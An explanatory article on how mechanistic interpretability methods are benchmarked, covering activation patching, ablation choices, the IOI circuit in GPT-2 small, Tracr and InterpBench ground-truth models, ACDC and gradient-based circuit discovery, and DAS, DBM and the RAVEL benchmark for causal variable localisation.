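# How to benchmark mechanistic interpretability methods: circuit localisation versus causal variable localisation

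## What the two kinds of method look for, and how interventions test them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the parts and quantities inside it. Anyone who has a network's weights can recompute every number it produces. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers therefore already have, in one sense, all the low-level causal facts, but they lack an account that a person can follow. Much of the field therefore works on localisation, the search for the part of a network responsible for a given behaviour.

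A circuit localisation method returns a set of components and connections, running from input to output, that together produce a behaviour. A causal variable localisation method returns the place in the network that holds one intermediate value, such as the carry in an addition. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores the two kinds of method on separate tracks. The evidence for both comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and observes the effect on the output.

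### The transformer as a graph

The networks studied are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each token position carries such a vector from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, while the stream itself does no processing.

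Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of a sentence can copy information from an earlier word. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The other main components, MLP blocks, are small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

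Because all components read from and write to one running sum, the residual stream, a researcher can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one component to any later component that reads its output. The edges share the stream instead of having separate connections, but because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can test an edge by changing one head's contribution to the input of a single later head and leaving it unchanged for all the others. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

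### Mary, John and the apple

In the best-known test case in the field, a model has to supply the word that follows "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and studied how GPT-2 small performs it. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the other. The model gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

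They chose the IOI task partly because a person can write down a procedure that solves it: list the names so far, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Researchers still use it, for other reasons as well. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it on GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a literature to compare with.

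### Activation patching

Activation patching needs a second sentence, the counterfactual input, which differs from the original in a chosen way. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the correct answer is "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, build their IOI pairs this way and describe the procedure as three runs. In the first, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher saves every component's activation (the numbers it outputs). In the second, the model processes the counterfactual and answers "John". The third run repeats the second, but the researcher replaces one head's activation with the one saved from the first run. If this shifts the model's output back towards "Mary", that head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

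Zhang and Nanda put the effect on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the logit difference (Mary minus John) is 3.5 on the original sentence, −3.5 on the counterfactual and 0 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 3.5 of the 7 points, so its effect is 0.5. A researcher can also patch the other way, putting the counterfactual activation into a run on the original sentence. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether the behaviour needs it.

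The counterfactual affects what the experiment can find. Both sentences above open with Mary and John in the same order, so a head that only registers which two names are present has much the same activation in both, and patching it changes little. Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences with three unrelated names, like "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave an apple to", so that no name was repeated. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it replaces one of the original names with a random one, the model only has to rank the right name above a random name.

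### Three ways to take a component out

Patching swaps one signal for another. Researchers often want to remove a signal instead, which they call ablation, but later components will still read some value in its place. For example, to ablate a head that writes "Mary" at the end of the sentence, researchers must choose a value to replace the head's output.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues also found the results noisy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats the objection but still uses zero ablation for its main measurements, with mean ablation as a check.

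Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. This keeps only the information that is constant across the set, so the choice of set matters. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over their three-name sentences.

The remaining option is to replace the head's activation with its activation on another input, either a random one (resample ablation) or the paired counterfactual. The network does produce this value on a real input, but the value also carries information from the other sentence.

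In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion means that the later layers no longer receive "Mary". Spoofing means that the replacement carries false information, such as that the name is "Anna", or clashes with what the intact components carry. To estimate how much spoofing contributes, they searched for the constant output that harms the model least. A constant holds no information about the sentence, so it already deletes everything the component carried about it. Zero, mean and resampled values hold none either, so by this argument any extra damage they do must be spoofing. On IOI, for the median head or MLP block of GPT-2 small, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling.

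Li and Janson propose using the best achievable performance as the baseline, though this is not a settled convention. Measured against that baseline, most of the effect of the usual ablations comes from something other than the loss of the component's information. The choice of ablation also changes how components rank. Importance under counterfactual ablation had a rank correlation of 0.83 with importance under mean ablation, but only 0.59 with importance under zero ablation. A method that keeps the top-ranked components can therefore return a different circuit when only the ablation changes.

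### Which heads and edges carry the answer

A circuit is a subset of the graph's nodes and edges that a researcher hypothesises carries out the task. To test it, the researcher ablates everything outside the subset and checks whether the model still outputs "Mary".

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 attention heads, and its core follows the three-step procedure. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name into the output. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits by path patching, a form of activation patching that alters a head's output only along chosen connections.

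With the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Researchers call this kind of agreement faithfulness, though the formula differs between benchmarks. The same paper gives reasons to be cautious about this number. Ablating all three Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated, so an ablation can make an important component look dispensable. A deliberately naive circuit without these backup heads also came closer to the full model than the complete circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 in logit difference instead of 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the circuit that leaves out more of the mechanism. In a search for the sets of heads whose removal would most separate the circuit from the model, some sets opened a gap of 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

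Wang and colleagues also limited their search to attention heads and left the MLP blocks running, even though GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed.

### Where the network keeps the position of the repeated name

The circuit shows that the S-Inhibition Heads matter, but not exactly what information they carry. Causal variable localisation is meant to answer questions like this.

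The researcher first writes down a small algorithm as a hypothesis about how the network solves the task. This algorithm is the high-level causal model, and each intermediate quantity in it is a causal variable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds *x* and *y* and then adds *z* to the subtotal, which is the causal variable. To test this, the researcher runs the algorithm on 1, 2, 3 but sets the subtotal to its value for 4, 5, 6, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the activation that supposedly holds the subtotal with its value from the run on 4, 5, 6. If the network also outputs 12, that is evidence that the activation holds the subtotal, since the two inputs by themselves give 6 and 15.

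This paired operation is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The part performed on the network is activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* proposes treating the two terms as synonyms. Running the algorithm as well adds an exact prediction of the output. It would be easier to train a classifier, or probe, to read the subtotal off the activation, but as Geiger and colleagues point out, a probe can succeed by using information that plays no causal part in the network's behaviour.

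The same reasoning works on Mary and John. An algorithm could note whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then output the other name. In the original sentence John came second, so the algorithm outputs the first name, Mary. The counterfactual swaps the opening names: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". John now comes first, so the algorithm outputs the second name, which is again Mary. Carrying the counterfactual's position over into the original sentence makes the algorithm output that sentence's second name, John, although it outputs Mary for both sentences without the intervention.

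Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on the network by patching in the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads from sentences with the opening names swapped. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now ranked higher, as the hypothesis predicts, but by a smaller margin than the right name had before. Further patches showed that this was because the same heads also carry the identity of the repeated name. Inverting the identity signal alone lowered the logit difference to 1.77, and inverting both identity and position brought it to −3.16. They could approximate the results with a sum in which position contributes plus or minus 2.31 and identity plus or minus 0.99.

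Because two variables share the outputs of four heads, swapping all four outputs changes both variables unless the counterfactual happens to keep one fixed. Swapping single coordinates may not help. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and the network stores position in their sum and identity in their difference. Replacing either number then changes both variables. If the vector is rewritten as a sum and a difference, each variable has its own coordinate. A featuriser is a function that converts a hidden vector to new coordinates like these. The researcher matches some of the new coordinates, called features, to the causal variable, swaps only those, and converts the result back so that the run can continue. One reason to expect the original coordinates to be unhelpful is that, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to fit would leave the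 network's behaviour unchanged.

Some featurisers, such as distributed alignment search (DAS) from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), are trained using the high-level causal model. Others, such as the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used to find features, are trained without one. An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than its input vector, that learns to rebuild the vector while keeping most of its hidden units at or near zero. Each hidden unit is a feature with its own direction in the original space. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the rebuilt vector is W_dec f(x) + b_dec, where f(x) lists the feature values, the columns of W_dec are the directions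 and b_dec is a constant.

### Why researchers wanted a benchmark

The experimenter has to choose a counterfactual, an ablation, a score and a set of components to search. For a long time, whoever proposed a new method also made those choices. Zhang and Nanda tested how much they matter. They patched single heads on IOI, corrupting the second "John" either by replacing it with the other name or by adding random noise to its vector. With the probability of the right answer as the score, name replacement flagged one of the three Name Mover Heads and neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads, while noise flagged no Name Mover Head and one Duplicate Token Head. Both tests used the same model, task and threshold for flagging a head.

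Mueller and colleagues describe the usual comparisons between methods as ad hoc, and note that papers on circuit methods and metrics tend to cover one or two tasks on one or two models. IOI is often one of those tasks, and its published solution is so widely known that an AI system that appears to discover the circuit may be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads, though the model credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

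Standard tasks and metrics would fix some of this, but researchers still could not count a method's hits and misses on a trained language model, because nobody knows the model's true circuit. The IOI circuit failed the hardest test in the paper that proposed it, and Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that recent evidence undermines the assumption that a model has one stable circuit per task. Researchers can therefore either build a network around a mechanism they chose in advance, or take a trained network and score a proposed explanation by how well it matches the network's behaviour under intervention.

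## Models built to contain a known circuit: Tracr and InterpBench

When researchers build a network to implement a chosen mechanism, they can compare the circuit a method finds with the known one, edge by edge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to build such a network. One is to compile a program directly into weights, as the Tracr compiler does. The other, used by the InterpBench benchmark, is to train a network under a constraint that makes it follow a given explanation.

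### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, like an MLP block. A select-aggregate operation selects which positions each position reads from and averages their values, like an attention head.

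Tracr's main example is a program that computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first of its three lines marks each position with 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selection. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

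Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations, works out which values each can take, and converts each operation separately into a hand-designed MLP block or attention head. It then assigns these components to layers so that each comes after those it depends on, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. The compiled example has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with twelve dimensions for the input, one for the marks and one for the fraction. One MLP block computes the marks and one attention head averages them, so the true circuit is known from the program.

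Trained models have very different weights from Tracr models. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and that its features never share dimensions, as they would in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by learning a linear map that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, so it could not serve as ground truth.

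### ACDC: pruning edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) made early use of Tracr models as a test. The paper's algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), automates the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand.

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it patches the incoming edges one by one, using a counterfactual input. After each patch it measures how far the output has moved from the full model's output, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If G is the full model and H the current circuit, ACDC deletes edge e when

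D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher τ usually gives a smaller circuit. Deleted edges stay patched while ACDC tests the rest, so each decision depends on the earlier ones, and in one of the tasks the order of testing changed the result. The method is also slow, because every test needs a new run of the model and GPT-2 small has about 32,900 edges when each head is split into its query, key and value inputs. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

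### Precision, recall and AUROC

Suppose a network has ten edges, three of which belong to the true circuit. A method ranks all ten by importance and places the true edges 1st, 3rd and 6th. If the researcher keeps the top four, the returned circuit contains two true edges and two false ones. Precision is the share of returned edges that are true, here 2/4 or 0.5. Recall is the share of true edges that the method returned, here 2/3 or 0.67.

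Both numbers depend on where the researcher cuts the list, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves down the list. The false positive rate is the share of false edges that end up in the circuit, which is 2/7 for the top four. The AUROC equals the share of true–false pairs in which the true edge ranks higher. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. The true edge in 1st place ranks above all seven false edges, the one in 3rd above six and the one in 6th above four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. ACDC doesn't rank edges, so researchers run it with many values of τ and draw the curve through the points given by the resulting circuits.

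When true edges are rare, a method can have a high AUROC but poor precision. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges. A method that found all of them, plus 3% of the other edges in GPT-2 small, would have an AUROC of at least 0.97, yet almost half the edges in its circuit would be false.

When ACDC patched in activations from another input, its edge AUROC was 0.679 on the Tracr model for the "x" program and 0.200, far below chance, on one that reverses a list. When Conmy and colleagues patched in zeros instead, ACDC scored 1.000 on both. In GPT-2 small, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.539 on IOI, and from 0.853 to 0.701 on Greater-Than, where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Zero is probably a harmless value in a Tracr model, where most activations are zero anyway, but not in a trained one. Anyone who tuned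 ACDC on these two Tracr models would have picked the ablation that did worse on GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 scores are uncertain, though, because they are measured against human-found circuits, which Conmy and colleagues warn probably include unneeded edges and miss important ones.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted models with known circuits, like Tracr's, but with weights that look like those of a trained model. They used a Tracr model as the high-level causal model and trained a new transformer to follow it. Each attention head in the Tracr model corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP block corresponds to the MLP block in the same layer. The new model has up to four heads per layer, so some heads are outside the circuit.

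Their method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), builds on an earlier one that turns interchange interventions from a test into a training signal. It draws two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*, and uses three losses:

- The interchange loss performs an interchange intervention from *s* into *b*, on one variable of the Tracr model and the matching component of the new model. It penalises any difference between their outputs.
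- The strictness loss sets a component outside the circuit to its value on *s* while the new model processes *b*. It penalises any departure from the correct answer for *b*.
- The behaviour loss runs the new model on *b* without intervention and penalises wrong answers.

The earlier method had no strictness loss, so it never intervened on components outside the circuit. Those components could affect the output even if the network passed every interchange test. In the models Gupta and colleagues trained that way, many of them did. With SIIT, they trained the 16 main models until both the interchange and the strictness tests succeeded every time on validation data. Patching a single outside component in these models usually changed none of the outputs, and never more than 9% of them.

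The strictness loss still allows a component outside the circuit to add the same constant on every input, because swapping its activation between inputs leaves a constant unchanged. Zero ablation removes the constant. In a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing tokens, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

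Training also patched only one outside component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced them all at once with their average activations, two classification models kept 100% accuracy, but another fell to 63%. They attribute such drops partly to activations moving outside their normal range. For models they added later, they patched a random half of the outside components together, so that the rest could not learn to act as backups, as some heads do in the IOI circuit.

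The evidence that SIIT models are realistic is indirect. On the "x" task, the KL divergence between the weight histograms of the SIIT model and an ordinarily trained model was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr model. However, two networks with similar weight histograms can still organise a computation differently. Gupta and colleagues also pruned the models with ACDC at different thresholds and measured their accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies of the SIIT models had a correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinarily trained models, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr models.

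### Five methods on sixteen models

InterpBench now has 86 models, but its published comparison of methods covers only the 16 main ones, all trained from Tracr programs. Gupta and colleagues later added 69 more, 59 of them from TracrBench, a separate collection of RASP programs. The remaining model follows a simplified IOI circuit.

InterpBench compares ACDC with four gradient-based methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the model's gradients to estimate the separate effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the model to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many. The comparison includes two versions of SP, one that selects nodes and one that selects edges.

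| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |

The effect size is the probability that a random AUROC from ACDC is higher than a random one from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP scored highest and were close together, followed by node SP, with EAP clearly last. The new benchmark did separate some methods, whereas earlier tests had failed to distinguish ACDC from SP. The order of the top three is much less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but finding no significant difference across 16 models does not show that the two methods are equal. They also call ACDC significantly better than edge SP, although the effect size is below 0.56, their threshold for a small effect.

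Some of the differences may come from the scoring. Node SP returns components instead of edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as part of its circuit whenever it connected two of those components. This adds a false edge wherever two components belong to the true circuit but the connection between them does not. The list of true edges can also vary. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also find that faithfulness can favour a worse circuit on InterpBench models, but they use a longer list of true edges than the benchmark provides. They note that the benchmark's own evaluator keeps whole nodes and that copying only the listed edges can leave out signals those nodes send, so they keep every outgoing edge of a retained node. A method's AUROC could therefore change without any change in the method.

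EAP's low score may have more to do with how the models were made. EAP depends on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. This weakens their argument that InterpBench is a worst case and that a method which fails on it will also fail on large language models. Lindner and colleagues had already warned that some methods might rely on features of real models that compiled ones lack. They recommend treating a pass on compiled models as a minimum requirement, which is easier to defend than treating a failure as final.

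### Whether the results carry over to language models

InterpBench circuits are very small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026) labelled the components in 84 of them and found an average of 1.94 per circuit. Many of the added programs just apply one function to each number, such as squaring it. By contrast, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, and the model does many things besides IOI.

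The models also differ in how much a single component affects the output. When Gupta and colleagues patched components one at a time, patching the median circuit component changed 99% of the outputs in their own IOI model and 1.4% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that GPT-2's circuit is more spread out or has more redundancy. A method that tests components one at a time gets a much clearer signal from the constructed model.

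There is also some evidence that the ranking changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of equal size in language models with more than 160 million parameters. The ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy and the EAP-IG circuits only 2–15%, although the two methods had been statistically tied on InterpBench. The team points out that keeping the top-ranked edges can leave disconnected pieces that do not work as a circuit. The two studies measure different things, and a method can rank most true edges highly but still miss one that the circuit needs. Even so, a researcher would not have expected so large a gap from the InterpBench result.

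Another objection is that people chose the circuits, and a network trained freely might solve the same task in another way. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) converted small trained transformers into RASP and searched for a smaller program that reproduced the behaviour. They often found a simple one when the model also worked on inputs longer than those in training. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that RASP programs are a reasonable model of some trained networks, at least small ones on algorithmic and formal language tasks. But Lindner and colleagues note that RASP cannot express components that only make a token somewhat more or less likely, which are common in language model circuits.

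More recent projects have mostly extended InterpBench without making its models much more like language models. Mueller and colleagues trained their own small IOI model for MIB so that one column of its circuit results could use known edges. The model has six layers with four heads each and took 70 hours to train on one H100 GPU. Khan and colleagues used the known programs to test explanation instead of localisation. They gave AI agents a circuit and asked what each component does, and the best agent chose the correct role from five labels 79% of the time. They left out IOI because an agent might remember the published answer.

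Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a graph neural network on the known circuits of 25 models, and it had a median edge AUROC of 0.946 on 16 others. A method trained this way might learn what SIIT circuits look like instead of how to find circuits in general, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to SIIT models. The training also gave no clear advantage over another method they adapted, which is fitted to each model separately without using the known circuits and scored 0.950. They also tried to add 30 new models, but only 8 passed their check that the trained network reproduced its program. The benchmark can only include circuits that can be trained into a network with SIIT, and those may be easier to find than others.

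*Tracr-Injection* (2025) responds more directly to the complaint about realism by training a known algorithm into an existing language model. A method would then have to find the algorithm among everything else the model has learned. So far, the injected algorithms have not worked consistently on inputs unlike those used to inject them, so the ground truth may be valid only for a narrow set of inputs. SIIT has the same restriction because its strictness loss constrains the components outside the circuit only on inputs from the task.

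## RAVEL and CausalGym: testing whether a method isolates one variable

The 2024 benchmarks RAVEL and CausalGym compare methods of causal variable localisation by using interchange interventions on ordinary trained language models. Distributed alignment search (DAS) or a variant of it scored highest on both, but on CausalGym it lost its lead on most models after a correction for how well it could score with meaningless labels.

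### How DAS finds a direction

DAS needs a high-level causal model and a guess about where the network keeps one of its variables, for example in the residual stream after layer 16, at the last token of a city's name. It then repeats these steps over many pairs of inputs:

1. Run the network on a base input and on a counterfactual input, called the source, and record the vector at the chosen place in each run.
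2. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the coordinate axes without stretching anything.
3. Replace the first *k* rotated coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run on the base input.
5. Compare the output with the one the high-level causal model gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer.

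The network's weights never change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

Only the *k* swapped directions affect the result, so current implementations learn just those. If they form the rows of a matrix W, the new vector is

h_new = (I − WᵀW) h_base + WᵀW h_source

where I is the identity matrix. WᵀW keeps the part of a vector that lies along the *k* directions, and I − WᵀW keeps the rest.

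*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates the point of the rotation with a tiny network that computes "A and B" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, and answers "true" if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer "false", while the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28) and the answer "true".

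The network represents A across both hidden numbers, along the direction (0.94, 0.34). The base vector has a component of 0 in this direction, and the source vector has a component of 1. Giving A its value from the source should change the answer to "true". Swapping the component along this direction does so, producing the hidden vector (0.60, 1.28). Replacing only the first hidden number gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which leaves the answer "false".

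The same paper trained a small network to output true when two pairs of objects both match or both differ, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D). The hypothesis was that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair match. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. For both of its DAS tests, the paper reports the best of three runs on training data.

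Features with a perfect score can still be misinterpreted. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found features that scored 1.00 and seemed to record whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A further rotation split these features almost perfectly into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, so the features held the words being compared but not necessarily the result of the comparison.

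The researcher still chooses the place and, in the original method, the number *k*. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns *k* along with the rotation. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out the larger demand that the researcher write an algorithm for the behaviour before studying the network, even though training uses only the algorithm's answers.

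### DBM, and the difference between causing and isolating

Desiderata-based masking (DBM), also known as differential binary masking, leaves the coordinates as they are and learns which ones to swap. It gives each feature a weight *s* between 0 and 1, and during training the network continues with the blend

(1 − s) × base value + s × source value

Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the output approaches the counterfactual answer. A penalty usually keeps the number of selected features small, and the procedure gradually pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. It then matches the features with weights near 1 to the variable.

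A precursor to the method, in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), learned which input tokens a model could do without. DBM works on any list of features, including single neurons and SAE features. It can't create a new direction, so it could not have found A from the two hidden numbers of the "A and B" network.

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, used such a mask to search the 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks of LLaMA-13B for the components that fetch the value of *x* in short arithmetic problems. The components had to meet two conditions. Patching them from a problem with a different *x* should give that problem's answer, and patching them from a problem that differs only in its operation, such as minus instead of plus, should leave the answer unchanged.

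A mask trained only on the first condition selected ten MLP blocks, mostly in late layers. It met that condition in 93% of test cases but the other in only 11%. Davies and colleagues suggest that these blocks write the finished answer into the residual stream, so patching them transfers the effect of the operation as well as that of *x*. A mask trained on both conditions selected nine attention heads and one MLP block, mostly in the middle of the model, and met the two conditions in 84% and 82% of cases. It also worked on multiplication, which was absent from training.

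Both sets of components cause the intended change, but only the second comes close to isolating the value of *x*. A benchmark that tested only the first condition would have ranked the wrong set higher.

### Paris, Tokyo and the two scores of RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on this distinction. It tests, for example, whether a method can change a model's representation of a city's continent without changing its representation of the city's language.

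The base prompt might be "Paris is in the continent of" and the source "Tokyo is a large city". If a proposed continent feature is right, swapping it should make the model answer "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". RAVEL scores the two outcomes separately:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps after which a question about the target attribute gets the source entity's answer.
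- **Iso** is the share of swaps after which a question about another attribute keeps its original answer, averaged over the other attributes.
- **Disentangle** is the average of Cause and Iso.

Swapping the whole vector replaces everything the model has stored about Paris at that position with what it has stored about Tokyo. The continent becomes Asia, as intended, but the language also becomes Japanese. A whole-vector swap that always worked would score 100% on Cause and 0% on Iso, or 50% overall. A method that changed nothing would also score about 50%, with the two scores reversed. A score therefore gives little evidence of isolation unless it is above 50%.

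The benchmark covers five types of entity.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

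Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 2,800 of these entities, choosing entities and prompts on which the model was usually right. They searched only the last token of the entity's name ("is" in "Paris"). One test used entities unseen in training, and another used new prompts about familiar entities. Unseen entities are a much harder test for some attributes. A linear probe predicted the latitude of familiar cities from new prompts with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy on new cities was only 18%.

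| Method | Supervision | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (PCA) | none | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | counterfactual answers | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | counterfactual answers | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | counterfactual answers | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | counterfactual answers | 60.1 | 65.6 |

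The numbers are Disentangle scores in per cent, averaged over the entity types. Ordinary DBM and DAS train only for Cause. Huang and colleagues introduced the multi-task versions, which add a loss that penalises changes to other attributes.

Only methods trained on interventions rise clearly above 50%. The SAE features often did very little, which their average score does not show. For the language of new cities, they scored 92% on Iso and 5% on Cause. But RAVEL's result also depends on how Huang and colleagues used the SAE. They chose features by training a classifier to predict the attribute, and as with any probe, the model may not use the features the classifier picks. The SAE also reconstructs the vector imperfectly, so a swap introduces errors. Mueller and colleagues later changed both procedures for MIB, using DBM to select the features and adding back the part of the base vector that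 the SAE loses.

Multi-task DAS improves on ordinary DAS because Iso rises by more than Cause falls. For the continents of cities outside the training set, Cause fell from 86% to 69%, while Iso rose from 67% to 92%. The improvement in isolation does generalise to new cities, but multi-task DAS was trained to isolate variables, and Huang and colleagues call it unsurprising that more supervision leads to higher scores.

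Averaging Cause and Iso can also make very different failures look alike. For the past tense of new verbs, ordinary DAS scored 92% on Cause and 12% on Iso because the feature it found changes nearly everything about the verb. Multi-task DAS scored 1% on Cause and 88% on Iso because its feature barely affects the past tense at all. Their Disentangle scores are 52% and 45%.

A low Iso score may also be due to the model rather than the method. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent were easier to separate. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be impossible to separate in a given model, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

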